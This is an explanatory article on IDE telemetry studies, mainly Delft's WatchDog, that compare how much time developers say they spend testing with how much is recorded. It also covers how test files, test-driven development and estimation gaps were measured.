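# How much developers test and how much they say they test: IDE telemetry studies and trust in an author's word

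## What developers say about testing and what can be recorded

Developers who joined a field study between 2014 and 2017 estimated that they spent about half of their time testing, but a recorder in their IDE measured about a quarter.

Most of them had installed WatchDog, a plugin that a group at Delft University of Technology built for the purpose. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the results, with data from 2,443 people in 118 countries. Whether the gap shows that people overrate their own diligence, as it seems to, depends on what counted as testing and how the time was measured.

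### Tests, production code and the IDE

A test, in the sense that matters here, is a piece of code that checks another piece of code. Most tests are small. In Java, with the widely used testing framework JUnit, a complete one can take three lines:

```
@Test public void addsTax() {
    assertEquals(121, priceWithTax(100));
}
```

The function `priceWithTax` is part of the product, say a web shop, so programmers call it production code. The test calls it with a price of 100 and compares the result with 121, the correct total at a tax rate of 21 percent. The test passes if the two numbers match. If someone later breaks the calculation, the test fails and the framework reports the failed comparison.

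A unit test exercises one small part of the product in isolation, an integration test checks several parts working together, and a system test checks the whole product. All three can be automated code of the same general form. In developer testing, the person who writes the production code also writes and runs such tests.

A test run is a single execution of one or more tests. Developers can start a run with a click in their IDE (integrated development environment), the program in which they edit, run and debug code, such as Eclipse, IntelliJ or Visual Studio. They can also type a command in a separate window, or leave the job to a continuous integration (CI) server, which builds the product and runs its tests whenever a developer submits a change.

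Some developers of Eclipse itself rely heavily on CI because running their user-interface tests would make their own machines unusable until the tests finished. Beller and colleagues describe how these developers submit untested changes to a review tool called Gerrit, and the CI server runs the tests. A change enters the shared code only if the tests pass; otherwise its author gets an email. A developer on that project may therefore never start a test in the IDE, even though every change they contribute to the product has been tested.

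Beller, Gousios and Zaidman (2015) gave the reason for recording in the IDE in *How (Much) Do Developers Test?*, a pilot study with 40 students. Developers switch between test code and production code as they work, so a conventional time sheet cannot separate the time spent on each. The stored history of a project's files does not help much either, since it preserves the results of the work without accurate timings. An IDE can directly record which file is open, when the developer types in it and when a test runs.

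The 2019 study used a narrow definition of testing. It deliberately left out tests run on the CI server or from the command line, manual testing, automatically generated tests, and the work of dedicated testers. A developer who spends an afternoon clicking through a web shop to look for faults is testing it in the ordinary sense, but that afternoon adds nothing to the recorded test time. The researchers tried to make developers' estimates comparable with the recorded times by asking specifically about automated JUnit tests on the estimate form.

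### Where the fifty percent came from

The belief that testing takes half of the effort is usually attributed to Frederick Brooks. In the second chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book about why large software projects run late, Brooks gave a rule of thumb for scheduling a software task. He allotted one third of the time to planning, one sixth to coding, one quarter to component test and early system test, and one quarter to system test with all components in hand. A twelve-month project would therefore have four months of planning, two of coding and six of testing.

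Brooks meant the rule to correct for optimism. He argued that programmers expect fewer bugs than they turn out to have, so testing is usually the worst-scheduled part of the work. Among projects with conventional schedules, he found that few set aside half of the time for testing, but most spent half on it anyway. Many were on schedule until system testing began, when a delay is unexpected and costs the most. The chapter doesn't say how many projects he looked at. It relies on his experience as a manager, which is reasonable evidence about schedules but fairly weak evidence about anything else.

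Brooks's schedule is also evidence about calendar time, and his main argument in the same chapter is that calendar time and labour are different things. If three people plan for four months, ten code for two, and four test for six, testing accounts for 24 of 56 person-months, or 43 percent. If ten people test instead of four, it accounts for 60 of 92, or 65 percent. Both projects follow Brooks's schedule exactly. Neither figure measures how any one developer spent the day, because the testers may not be the people who wrote the code. Beller and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 discussion that Brooks's numbers cover all of development, not just software developers.

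Brooks and WatchDog also differ in what they count as testing, though this gets less attention. Brooks described the testing half of his schedule as time for the "debugging of completed code", so it includes repairing the faults that tests reveal. WatchDog sorts time by the file on the screen. If a developer spends three hours fixing a fault in `priceWithTax` after a failed test, those hours belong to Brooks's testing phase, but WatchDog records them as work on production code.

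The other difference is planning, which takes up a third of Brooks's schedule but isn't counted in the Delft measure. That measure divides the time a developer spends reading and writing test code by the time spent on test and production code together. Without planning, testing takes up three quarters of Brooks's schedule, so his rule applied to the IDE would predict 75 percent, though the two figures would still measure different things.

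A proportion of a project's schedule became a belief about a developer's working day. The surviving texts show how the wording changed, but they do not establish who copied whom. In December 1974, the trade magazine *Datamation* printed an extract from Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1974), drawing on the pages in which the rule appears. An undated lecture slide from the University of California, Irvine, *Myths—Not Planning for Testing*, keeps the idea of a suggested schedule but condenses the two quarters to "50% of time to Testing", omitting the word "debugging". The *Little Book of Testing* (1999), a guidebook for managers, warns that more than half of a complex program's total effort can go to test and evaluation. This figure measures effort instead of months, but it still covers a whole program and describes only what can happen.

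The Delft papers describe Brooks's claim inconsistently. In the student pilot, by Beller and colleagues, the abstract says the claim is about "project effort", the introduction says it is about the development time of a software product, and the summary says it is about software engineering effort. The pilot adds that the estimate was still circulating widely in recent literature. *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs*, the first report on practising developers, by Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2015), quotes Brooks as writing "testing consumes half of the development time", but those words do not occur in the chapter that contains the rule. Later, the same paper says everybody seems to know that "testing takes 50% of your time", which applies the figure to a person's time rather than a project's.

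The students in the pilot spent 9 percent of their recorded time on test code, though they had estimated 27 percent, and half of them spent 4 percent or less. The more interesting result is that the recordings contradict the students' own estimate. Beller and colleagues concluded that the recordings also clearly contradict Brooks, but they do not, because Brooks made no claim about the hours that individual programmers spend in test files.

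For the same reason, the developers' average answer in the 2019 study, 49.5 percent, cannot confirm Brooks's half, even though the two are close. The numbers measure different quantities, and the match may reflect the folklore or be a coincidence. Not all developers give an answer near half, either. In *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023), more than 80 percent of the participants put testing at less than 40 percent of their working hours.

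### Three statements an author can make

"I test my code" can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each of them.

One kind of claim is an estimate of time, such as "half my time goes on tests." Few people track their time over the weeks or months needed to know this. The WatchDog users gave their estimates when they registered a project, so they were probably relying partly on memory and partly on a forecast. To check such an estimate, a researcher needs a long, timed record of work on test and production code, because projects alternate between periods of heavy implementation and heavy testing. Five months may not cover a full cycle, which is one reason the Delft group extended its study to two and a half years. A developer can honestly give an estimate that is slightly or badly wrong.

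Developers also make claims about practice, such as "this project has tests" or "we work test-first". The registration form asked about the use of JUnit and test-driven development (TDD), in which the developer writes a failing test before the production code that makes it pass. To check such claims, the researcher looks for any recorded instance of the practice instead of measuring how much of it there was. In the 2015 field study, Beller and colleagues found evidence of someone reading, editing or running a JUnit test in only 47 percent of the projects whose developers had said they had them.

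That result should be read cautiously. One recorded trace of testing confirms that a project has tests, but weeks without one don't rule them out, because developers may not have touched the tests in that time. The less of a developer's work is recorded, the more likely this mistake becomes. The larger dataset supports this explanation. Beller and colleagues found traces of testing in 43 percent of projects reported to have tests, but in 73 percent when they included only 181 active users and weighted them equally. Much of the apparent untruthfulness was probably due to a shortage of data. Claims to practise TDD are also hard to check, because the researchers had to define it as a sequence of edits and test runs that software could recognise. A developer with a looser idea of TDD could sincerely claim to practise it and still fail the check.

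A claim about one change, such as "I ran the tests and they passed," is different because it concerns a single event, and the author typically makes it soon afterwards, when handing the work to somebody else. Checking it requires an execution record rather than a count of hours. This is a log, produced by the tool and not the author, of which tests ran, their results and their place in the order of events. The order matters because a run before the last edit did not test the code as submitted. The phrase "the tests" also needs to be defined. In the 2019 data, 86 percent of test runs in the IDE contained a single test case, so a developer could run one test out of several hundred, see it pass, and write that sentence without feeling that it was a lie.

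The IDE studies checked developers' estimates of time and claims about practice, but not their claims about individual changes. WatchDog logged the test runs that developers started in the IDE and the results, which provided much of the record needed to check such claims. But the researchers asked their questions at registration and did not collect what developers later said about particular changes. Even with those statements, a missing run would have been weak evidence that a developer had not run the tests, since they could have used the command line or the CI server.

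The Delft researchers doubt survey answers that nobody has cross-checked, especially from respondents they do not know. They do not conclude that people who double their testing time on a form will also exaggerate when they submit code. A developer can badly misjudge the hours they spent testing over a few months and still report each test run correctly. Someone who knows their hours exactly can also write "tests pass" out of habit.

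An estimate of time spent testing and a claim to have tested one change can also be wrong for different reasons. Poor memory for durations can distort the estimate, but it hardly explains a mistake about whether one ran the tests ten minutes ago. The claim may also help get the change accepted, whereas an answer on a registration form has no such reward. Evidence on such claims has to come from studies that have both the statement and a record of what was run, as some recent work does for coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands by themselves.

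## How the IDE studies measured testing

For his master's thesis, *Measuring time distribution of engineering test and production code*, Willems (2013) wrote the first version of WatchDog to measure how developers divide their time. He decided against asking them at the end of the day because people forget interruptions such as a coffee break or a colleague's question, and nobody wants to fill in a form every evening. WatchDog had to work without the developer's help, without slowing down the IDE and without leaking a company's code. Nine developers used it for between two and seven months. According to Levaja's *WatchDog For IntelliJ* (2016), they had to send in their data files by hand, which limited how many people could take part.

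The Delft group rebuilt the plugin in 2014 so that it uploaded its data automatically, and Levaja later adapted it from Eclipse to IntelliJ.

### From events to intervals

Each time the IDE starts, WatchDog registers listeners, which are pieces of code that the IDE calls whenever an event happens, such as a file opening, the text scrolling, a character changing or a test run finishing. Hundreds of these events can occur in a minute, so the plugin groups them on the developer's machine into intervals, each with a type, a start time and an end time.

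WatchDog uses three types of interval to measure testing. A Reading interval covers time the developer spends moving around in a file open in the editor without changing it. A Typing interval covers time spent changing the file. A JUnitExecution interval records one test run in the IDE, including its result, duration and test cases.

Suppose a developer opens the file with `priceWithTax` at 10:00:00, scrolls down five seconds later and starts to type at 10:00:12. WatchDog records twelve seconds of Reading and opens a Typing interval. If she switches to the test file at 10:03, the Typing interval on production code ends at once and an interval on test code begins. Reading and Typing intervals cannot overlap, so WatchDog doesn't count the same time twice.

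Typing is easy to detect because it changes the file. Reading does not change the file, and Willems conceded that software can never be sure a developer is reading from the screen. It can only infer this from hints such as an open file, a moving cursor or a scroll bar.

Breaks can inflate recorded working time. Willems gave the example of a developer who works on a file for ten minutes, goes to lunch for an hour, comes back and closes it. Without a correction, the record would show 70 minutes of work. WatchDog therefore closes a Reading or Typing interval after 16 seconds without activity. Beller and colleagues note that about 15 seconds is standard for plugins of this kind. But a developer who stares at a difficult test for two minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard is credited with at most 16 seconds. This distorts the comparison between test and production code only if such pauses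 are more common in one than in the other, and researchers cannot tell from the recordings whether they are.

Versions after Willems's prototype also end an interval as soon as the developer switches to another program, so ten minutes of reading about JUnit on a website count as neither testing nor production work. Willems had decided against this for typing, because a developer who opens a browser to copy a line from a library's documentation has not really stopped working on the file.

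A session contains all the intervals between opening the IDE and closing it or suspending the computer. The researchers used sessions as a rough substitute for tasks, assuming that people close their IDE or laptop when they finish something rather than at random.

WatchDog kept the intervals on the developer's disk, so that it also worked offline, and sent them to the group's server as JSON, a common text format. The server checked them for obvious errors and stored them in a database. An analysis program then produced the study's figures, as well as reports for the users.

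WatchDog kept the code on the developer's machine. For each file, it sent a hash of the name (a string computed from the name that allows matching without revealing it), the number of lines, and a label for test or production code. For each Typing interval, it also sent the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the old text into the new. Beller and colleagues wrote that this privacy protection limited what they could learn from the student pilot. If a developer edited a failing test and it then passed, they could not tell whether he had corrected the test or made its check easier to satisfy.

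### Which files counted as tests

WatchDog labelled a Java file as a test if it met any one of four conditions:

1. The file imports JUnit and contains at least one method that carries the `@Test` annotation or follows the older naming style, as in `testAddsTax`.
2. The file imports another common testing library, such as Mockito or PowerMock, which provide stand-ins for parts of the product that a test does not need to run for real.
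3. The filename contains "Test".
4. The file's path within the project contains "test", in capitals or not.

All other Java classes counted as production code. Other files, such as XML configuration files, went into a separate category, and the comparison excluded the time spent on them.

Only the JUnit condition picks out tests that a developer can run in the IDE. The others are meant to catch files that belong to testing but aren't runnable tests. In Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, test code goes in a folder named `src/test/java`, so the path condition covers everything in that folder, even a class that only creates sample customers for the tests to use. Including such files seems right for a measure of time spent on testing.

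The conditions on names also match files unrelated to testing. Willems refused to rely on filenames for this reason and required both a JUnit import and a `@Test` annotation. His example was a class called `Test.java` that prints "hello world" to show that a new project builds. The later rules would count this class as a test, along with a `TestResult` class for pupils' marks in school examination software. If the path condition matches "test" anywhere in a path, as the published description suggests, files in a folder named `contest` would also count.

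The definition is much less likely to miss a real test, which would have to lack all four marks. Projects that follow the usual Java conventions rarely contain such a test. Beller and colleagues therefore called their definition "very lenient" and said that it probably overestimates the number of tests. Counting too many tests raises the recorded time on tests, so it would tend to hide an overestimate by the developers rather than create one.

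### What developers answered at registration

After installing WatchDog, developers used a wizard of several pages in the IDE to register themselves and then the project they were working on. The accompanying voluntary survey asked about JUnit, test-driven development, other testing frameworks, programming experience, and whether and how the developer tested.

In WatchDog, a project was one Eclipse workspace or one IntelliJ project. A workspace can hold several unrelated pieces of software, so the wizard included a question about whether everything in it belonged to one larger project. Developers could register any number of projects and choose whether to turn on recording for each. At first, registered users outnumbered registered projects. Levaja suspected that people gave up between the two registration forms, so the group merged them into one of half the length.

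Developers estimated their testing time in the wizard with a slider that had production code at one end and test code at the other. The slider started in the middle, and they had to move it before going on. Setting it to 30 percent test code also set production code to 70 percent.

The slider estimate is easier to compare with the recorded intervals than an answer to the usual survey question about what share of working time goes to testing. Someone who spends half the week in meetings might truthfully answer "10 percent" to that question and still divide their programming time evenly between tests and production code. The slider and the recorded intervals both exclude meetings and cover only the split between tests and production code, at least if the developer read the question as the researchers meant it.

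A project's recorded figure accumulated for as long as the developer kept the plugin, and users could compare it with their own estimate. *How to Catch 'Em All* by Beller, Levaja and colleagues (2016) includes a sample report for a project whose developer estimated spending 50 percent of their time on tests and actually spent 44 percent.

### FeedBag++ and the Visual Studio data

WatchDog covered only Java, and most people installed it for its reports on testing. For the 2019 study, the Delft group added data from FeedBag++, a tool that the KaVE project at the Technical University of Darmstadt had built for other purposes. FeedBag++ recorded how C# programmers used Visual Studio, and its makers advertised it mainly for its code completion, which suggests code as the programmer types.

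FeedBag++ sent its raw events to the server without grouping them. The researchers had to reconstruct the intervals afterwards by applying WatchDog's rules to the stored events:

| WatchDog interval | How the researchers rebuilt it from FeedBag++ events |
|---|---|
| Reading | A file opens or comes back into focus; the interval lasts until another activity interrupts it or the inactivity limit passes |
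| Typing | The developer edits the file; the number of edits replaces the edit distance, which FeedBag++ did not record |
| JUnitExecution | The developer runs NUnit tests, the C# counterpart of JUnit tests, in the test runner of the ReSharper extension |
| IDE session | Visual Studio starts up and shuts down |

The number of edits was a reasonable replacement for edit distance. In the WatchDog data, which included both measures, it correlated with the amount of changed code at 0.88 for production code and 0.86 for tests. The conditions for identifying test files were of the same kind as before, but used the names of C# testing libraries instead of Java ones.

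Java programmers often keep tests and production code in one project, whereas Visual Studio usually puts them in two. The researchers therefore had to match test projects with the production code they belonged to. Otherwise, one piece of software would have appeared as two projects, one with no tests and one with only tests.

To check the conversion, they wrote automated tests and built a viewer that showed the resulting intervals on a timeline. They also recorded short staged programming scenes with FeedBag++ and compared the intervals with what the person had done. These checks show that the conversion followed WatchDog's definitions, but they don't independently support those definitions, because the 16-second limit and the lenient recognition of tests apply to both sets of data.

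FeedBag++ had no comparable survey. Its data add to the evidence on how much time developers spend on tests, but it is unknown whether its users would have overestimated that time.

### Test share and estimation gap

Two formulas relate the recordings to the slider. Time on test code is the total length of all Reading and Typing intervals on files that WatchDog labelled as tests, and time on production code is the same total for the other Java or C# classes.

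```
test share     = time on test code / (time on test code + time on production code)

estimation gap = estimated test share − recorded test share
```

If a developer spends 6 hours on production code and 2 hours on tests, her test share is 2 / (6 + 2), or 25 percent. If she had set the slider to 50 percent, her estimation gap is 50 − 25 = 25 percentage points. She also overestimated her testing twofold, since 50 is twice 25. The Delft papers use both expressions. A developer who estimated 10 percent and recorded 5 also overestimated twofold, but her gap is only 5 points.

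The gap can be negative, and would be −100 points for a developer who expected to work only on production code but worked only on tests. Beller and colleagues subtract the estimated share of production code from the recorded share, which gives the same result (75 − 50 = 25).

Counting reading time makes a large difference to the test share. Willems illustrated his measure with an invented day on which a developer writes tests for a colleague's untested code. She spends 160 minutes reading tests and 150 writing them. She also spends 250 minutes reading production code and 125 writing it. Her test share is 310 minutes out of 685, or 45 percent. If only writing counted, her test share would be 150 minutes out of 275, or 55 percent. Someone who thinks of testing as writing tests could remember the same day accurately and still give a different estimate.

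Beller and colleagues left the time tests take to run out of the formula because developers can usually keep working during a run and most runs in the IDE last only seconds. A developer who waits idly for a slow suite to finish therefore records almost no testing time for the wait.

### Averaging over projects or over hours

There are two ways to combine the results from single projects into an overall figure, and they can give very different answers. Suppose one developer records 100 hours on a project and spends 5 percent of them on tests, while another records 10 hours and spends 51 percent of them on tests.

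The per-project average weights both projects equally, which gives (5 + 51) / 2 = 28 percent. The pooled average adds up the hours first. The large project contributes 5 hours of testing and the small one 5.1, for a total of 10.1 hours out of 110, or about 9 percent.

Both calculations are valid. The per-project average describes a typical project, and the pooled average describes a typical recorded hour. The per-project average is better for judging how well developers know their own habits, because each estimate is about one project and a poor estimate should count equally whatever the project's size. Its weakness is that a project with half an hour of data counts as much as one with half a year, though half an hour is weak evidence of anyone's habits.

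The pooled average has the reverse problem, because a few very active people can determine the result. In the 2019 study, 378 of the 2,443 users supplied 80 percent of all intervals. The per-project average was 28 percent, while the pooled average was 11 percent.

The estimates need to be averaged the same way as the recorded shares, whether per project or weighted by hours. Suppose the developer on the large project had estimated 20 percent and the one on the small project 70 percent. Per project, the average estimate is 45 percent and the gap between estimated and recorded shares is 17 points. Weighted by hours, the average estimate is about 25 percent and the gap is about 15 points. Comparing the per-project estimate of 45 percent with the pooled recorded share of 9 percent would give a gap of 36 points, more than twice the gap from either method.

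Beller and colleagues also drew a normalised sample so that no user had very little data or an overwhelming amount. They kept the users with the most sessions, who together accounted for 80 percent of all sessions. This left 181 people with at least 88 sessions each, and the researchers picked 88 sessions at random from each person. Because the sample equalises sessions rather than hours, people with long sessions still supply more of the recorded time.

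### Recognising test-driven development

To check for test-driven development, the researchers sorted each session's intervals by start time, kept only the Typing intervals and test runs, and searched the resulting sequence for a pattern.

The strict pattern follows the textbook:

```
test passes → edit test → test fails → edit production code → test passes
```

A developer who wants `priceWithTax` to handle a reduced tax rate would first run the existing test and see it pass. She would then add a check for the new rate, run the test and see it fail, then change the function and rerun the test until it passes. If she changed the function before writing the check, the sequence would not match.

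Beller and colleagues found that even people who work test-first have trouble keeping to this order. In Java, a test for a function that does not exist yet will not compile, so the developer has to create at least an empty function before the test can run and fail. This mixes production code into the step reserved for the test. Other developers skip a run because they already know its outcome, for example from seeing the test pass the evening before. The lenient pattern allows such shortcuts, and a cycle can begin directly with an edit to the test.

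Another pattern covers refactoring, in which the developer reorganises code without changing what it does. Edits to tests and production code may come in any order, provided that the tests pass at the end. The researchers included this pattern because refactoring is part of test-driven development. The proportion of a sequence that fits the patterns shows how closely the developer followed the method. If 5 of the 20 steps in a session fit, the figure is 25 percent.

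Beller and colleagues asked Kent Beck, Martin Fowler and David Heinemeier Hansson whether the model of test-driven development in their 2015 paper was mistaken. Beck had proposed the method, and the other two had been debating its merits with him in public. Fowler and Heinemeier Hansson replied, and the objection the group reports from them was about who took part in the study, not about the patterns. Still, a developer who followed every step but ran her tests from the command line would not match the strict pattern, because WatchDog would record her edits but not her test runs.

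## What the logs recorded and what developers had said

The Delft group used WatchDog to study students, then Eclipse users, then developers in four IDEs. Levaja added a small study of IntelliJ users in his thesis. Developers in all these groups seldom ran tests in the IDE. How well they knew their own habits varied much more from group to group.

### Who took part

Beller and colleagues first studied students to calibrate their measurements. They asked 165 students in a ten-week software engineering course at Delft to install the plugin, and 40 of them supplied data from 24 projects. Teams of five or six were building a small game in Java. Their tests had to execute at least 75 percent of the program's statements, a measure called statement coverage, so every team had to do some testing.

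Practising developers were harder to recruit. A social media campaign brought in two new users, even though people had retweeted the group's messages more than 60 times. The researchers then raffled off prizes, wrote for programming magazines, spoke at conferences and contacted 16,058 Java developers on GitHub. For the first field study, Beller and colleagues used recordings made between 1 November 2014 and 1 March 2015 from 416 Eclipse users in 68 countries. These users had registered 460 projects, and six in ten had less than three years of programming experience.

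Together they had Eclipse open for 24,255 hours, which the researchers converted into 13.7 developer-years of 1,770 hours each. Developers aren't always working in an IDE when it is open. According to a sample project report in Levaja's thesis, the average user was active for 40 percent of the time Eclipse was open.

Levaja used the same scripts to repeat the 2015 analysis on 33 IntelliJ users and their 48 projects. His data cover 847 hours with the IDE open, from September 2015 to January 2016. By then people could register anonymously and skip the survey, so he had fewer estimates to check.

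The largest study went online in November 2017 and appeared in print in 2019. It covers September 2014 to March 2017, and Beller and colleagues put the recorded work at 161 developer-years. The 2,443 developers registered 3,508 projects and produced 77,110 sessions. Most of the data comes from Eclipse, which had 2,200 users and accounts for 146 of the 161 years. The rest comes from 117 users of IntelliJ, 71 of Android Studio (an IDE for Android apps, built on IntelliJ) and 55 of Visual Studio.

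The field studies overlap, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 2019 data include the recordings of the 416 Eclipse users, and the IntelliJ recordings start in June 2015, so they also cover the months of Levaja's study. Only the student data are separate from the other sets.

The table gives the main figures. In the rows marked "by hours", the researchers pooled all recorded time, and the other time shares count each project equally. A dash means the researchers gave no comparable figure.

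| | Students, 2015 | Eclipse users, 2015 | IntelliJ users, 2016 | Four IDEs, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 416 | 33 | 2,443 |
| Projects | 24 | 460 | 48 | 3,508 |
| Recorded work | 4.2 years | 13.7 years | 847 hours | 161 years |
| Projects with any test activity | – | 43% | 56% | 43% |
| Projects with tests runnable in the IDE | – | 19% | 52% | 17% |
| Sessions with a test run, where one was possible | – | 15% | 11% | 8% |
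| Test runs per session that had any | – | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| Test runs that failed | – | 65% | 65% | 57% |
| Estimated test share | 27% | 37% | 36% | 49% |
| Recorded test share | 9% | 23% | 40% | 28% |
| Estimated test share, by hours | – | 48% | 29% | – |
| Recorded test share, by hours | – | 25% | 36% | 11% |
| Projects said to have JUnit tests that showed any | – | 47% | 73% | 43% |
| Projects said to follow TDD that matched the pattern | – | 12 of 93 | – | 47 of 574 |

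### How often developers ran tests

In the largest study, Beller and colleagues found test activity in 1,498 of the 3,508 projects, or 43 percent. They counted a project if its developer opened, changed or ran a test even once. In 594 projects, or 17 percent, there were tests that the developer could run in the IDE. Eclipse projects showed test activity more often (46 percent) than projects in the other IDEs (26 to 28 percent). The researchers suspected that this was because they had advertised WatchDog as a testing tool mostly to Eclipse users.

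These percentages are low partly because the researchers recorded few sessions from most projects. The 594 projects with runnable tests supplied 59,198 of the 77,110 sessions, about 100 each. The other 2,914 projects supplied about six each, and a developer can go six sessions without opening a test. In the normalised sample, which has 88 sessions from every user, 29 percent of projects had runnable tests and 58 percent showed test activity, which still leaves about four in ten with none.

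Developers who had runnable tests didn't run them often. They ran at least one test in 4,726 of the 59,198 sessions in which they could have, or 8 percent. In 27 percent of the projects with runnable tests, WatchDog and FeedBag++ never recorded a test run. But sessions with at least one test run had 15 on average. Developers seem to test in bursts. Someone working on `priceWithTax` might run its test every few minutes for an afternoon and then run no tests for two weeks.

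The rate was higher in the 2015 field study, where 527 of 3,424 sessions, or 15 percent, contained a test run. The newly added IDEs don't explain the drop, because the rate for Eclipse alone was 8.1 percent in the later data. A difference in counting may explain some of it. In 2015, Beller and colleagues counted only sessions from the 73 projects in which someone had run a test, whereas the later count appears to include every project with a runnable test.

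The students ran tests 4.5 times a day on average, roughly once every 50 minutes of recorded time. Beller and colleagues had expected more from their own programming experience. They were also surprised that students could meet a 75 percent coverage requirement while spending less than a tenth of their time on tests. Coverage only shows which statements ran during the tests, so a team can raise it with a few broad tests that run most of the game and check very little.

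### What a test run consisted of

Few runs covered much of a project. In the 2019 data, 86 percent of runs contained a single test case, and only 2.2 percent contained more than 50. In the 2015 field study, developers ran 1 percent or less of the available tests in half of the runs, and the complete set in only 3.7 percent. Running a single test makes sense while a developer is working on the function it checks, but it doesn't show whether the change broke something elsewhere.

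Slow test runs hardly explain this habit, since half took no more than half a second and more than three quarters took less than five seconds. Visual Studio was the exception, with a median of 11 seconds and nearly a third of runs lasting more than a minute. Beller and colleagues suggested that C# tests may need more preparation, and that Visual Studio's times may include pauses when a developer stops a test to inspect it.

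Developers who narrowed a test run mostly did so to investigate a failure. The researchers found 1,719 cases in which someone reran only some of the tests from the previous run. In 95 percent of them, the developer picked out one test, for example to find out why it had failed. In 5 percent, the developer left out a few tests, perhaps because they were known to be broken and got in the way.

In the 2019 study, 40,700 of 70,951 test runs failed, or 57 percent. (The paper's discussion section says 65 percent, which is the figure from 2015.) A run counted as failed if the code did not compile, the program crashed during the test, or a check such as `assertEquals` was not met. People run tests while the code is unfinished, and test-driven development requires a failing run in every cycle, so a high failure rate is not a sign of careless work. But it does mean that a log entry showing only that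 tests were run is poor evidence that they passed.

Across 134 projects with at least ten test cases each, a quarter of the test cases accounted for three quarters of the failures.

After a test failed, developers read the test first in about half of the cases and the production code first in about a fifth. In 2015, the researchers had reported the opposite, that more than 60 percent of developers went straight to the production code. While preparing the later paper, they discovered that the IDE had recorded the events correctly but a bug in their analysis program had swapped the two labels. Levaja had used the group's scripts and also reported that developers read production code first, so his result probably contains the same error.

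Half of the failing tests that later passed did so within four minutes, and three quarters within 15. The researchers never saw a successful run for 32 percent of the failing tests. Some of these may have passed later on a CI server or under a new name, but the researchers thought renaming was rare and concluded that developers leave a substantial number of tests broken for some time.

Some tests passed a few minutes after failing because they were flaky, not because anyone had fixed them. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. For example, if `priceWithTax` fetches the current tax rate from a server that occasionally takes too long to respond, its test will sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the calculation.

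Beller and colleagues counted a test as flaky if it gave different results in the same session with no edits to the code between runs. They compared runs only within a session because, between sessions, a developer could have brought in code from outside the IDE without the plugin recording it. On average, 12 percent of a project's tests were flaky, but at least half of the projects had no flaky tests, and in a quarter of the projects the share was about 16 percent or more. When a test is flaky, a developer can truthfully report that it passed, and a colleague can then see it fail on the same code.

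### Whether developers ran tests after changing code

The researchers also checked whether sessions with more editing had more test runs. For each session, they totaled the changes to test code, the changes to production code and the test runs, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of totals. The correlation is 1 if sessions with more of one always have more of the other, −1 if they always have less, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

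In the 2019 data, changes to test code correlated with test runs at 0.65, which Beller and colleagues called moderate. People who work on a test tend to run it. Changes to production code correlated with test runs at only 0.39. The values in the 2015 field study were almost identical, at 0.66 and 0.38. Both correlations were lower among Levaja's IntelliJ users, at 0.41 and 0.27.

The researchers suggested that developers who change a line of production code may not run the tests because they are confident that "this change cannot possibly break the tests". This is a guess, since the researchers had no record of what the developers were thinking. It fits the data, but developers may instead be leaving the check to the CI server, which would fit equally well.

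Changes to tests and changes to production code correlated at only 0.31. The researchers took this to mean that developers do not change the two together, and that few can be practising test-driven development, which would produce a closer correlation. But this figure mostly reflects Eclipse, where the correlation was 0.26. It was 0.58 in IntelliJ and 0.73 in Visual Studio, which counts as strong on the researchers' own scale. Far fewer people used those two IDEs, but the values differ too much to support one statement about developers in general.

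These correlations use totals for a whole session, so they cannot show whether a developer tested the final version of the code. Someone who runs tests ten times in the morning and then edits all afternoon without testing can have the same totals as someone who tests after every edit. WatchDog did record the order of events, and the researchers used it to detect test-driven development, but they did not report how often a session ended with untested changes.

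Beller and colleagues also examined whether developers run quick tests more often. If they did, the correlation between test duration and the number of runs in a session would be negative. It was slightly positive, at 0.27, and in Android Studio it reached 0.83. They thought developers might find slower tests more useful because those tests check more. Android developers often have to start a simulated phone to test anything of substance, and a test that avoids this may not be very useful.

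### Estimated and recorded time

Students overestimated their testing by the largest factor, estimating 27 percent when the logs recorded 9. Beller and colleagues noticed that the extremes of the two distributions were closer together, with the highest estimates around 44 percent and the highest recorded shares around 34. They took this to support the idea that students who test a lot, or not at all, know that they are unusual. But the highest estimates may not have come from the students with the highest recorded shares, so the comparison can't show how accurately any of them judged their own testing.

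The 2015 paper reports that the 416 Eclipse users estimated they spent 48 percent of their time on tests and actually spent 25 percent. Both averages are weighted by hours, so the well-known result that developers think they spend half their time on tests but really spend a quarter depends, in this study, on the people who supplied the most data. When each project counts equally, developers overestimated by 14 points on average. Levaja gives the shares behind that figure as 37 percent estimated and 23 percent recorded, so the developer on a typical project overestimated by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 2.

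The 2019 figures of 49 percent estimated and 28 percent recorded count each project once, so they are comparable to the earlier study's 37 and 23 percent rather than its 48 and 25. The recorded share rose by 5 points and the estimate by 12, which widened the gap from 14 points to 21. Beller and colleagues reported that developers in the 2019 study overestimated their testing by a factor of 1.75.

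The average test share by hours in the 2019 data was 11 percent, but it ranged from 1.5 percent in IntelliJ to 40 percent in Visual Studio. The researchers called these differences implausibly large, which is fair, since a few heavy users could produce them. They turned to the normalised sample and found a test share of 26 percent, close to the 28 percent for the average project. They concluded from these figures that developers spend about a quarter of their time on tests.

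Developers using different IDEs did not misjudge their time in the same way:

- Eclipse users estimated 44 percent and recorded 27, so they overestimated by 17 points.
- IntelliJ users estimated 36 percent and recorded 38. They underestimated by about 2 points on average.
- Android Studio users estimated 27 percent and recorded 51, an underestimate of 23 points.

Visual Studio users, for whom there are no estimates, recorded 27 percent.

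The IntelliJ average makes those developers look better informed than they were, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Their individual errors ranged from about 40 points too low to 50 points too high, with no cluster of projects around zero. The comparison is also small, with 67 IntelliJ projects and 20 Android Studio projects. The Android figure in particular could change a great deal with a few more users.

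The estimates by IDE are inconsistent with the overall estimate of 49, because no weighted average of 44, 36 and 27 can exceed 44. Either the overall figure includes answers from projects that the researchers left out of the comparison by IDE, or one of the calculations is wrong. Since nearly all of the projects were in Eclipse, the average overestimate may be nearer to 17 points than to 21.

Levaja's smaller group of IntelliJ users also underestimated their testing, by 4 points per project and 7 points by hours. He concluded that they were more aware of their habits than Eclipse users. Some of his users are probably among the 67 IntelliJ projects in the later study, and the wide scatter there is evidence against his conclusion. In such a small group, an average error near zero could easily come from large errors that cancelled out.

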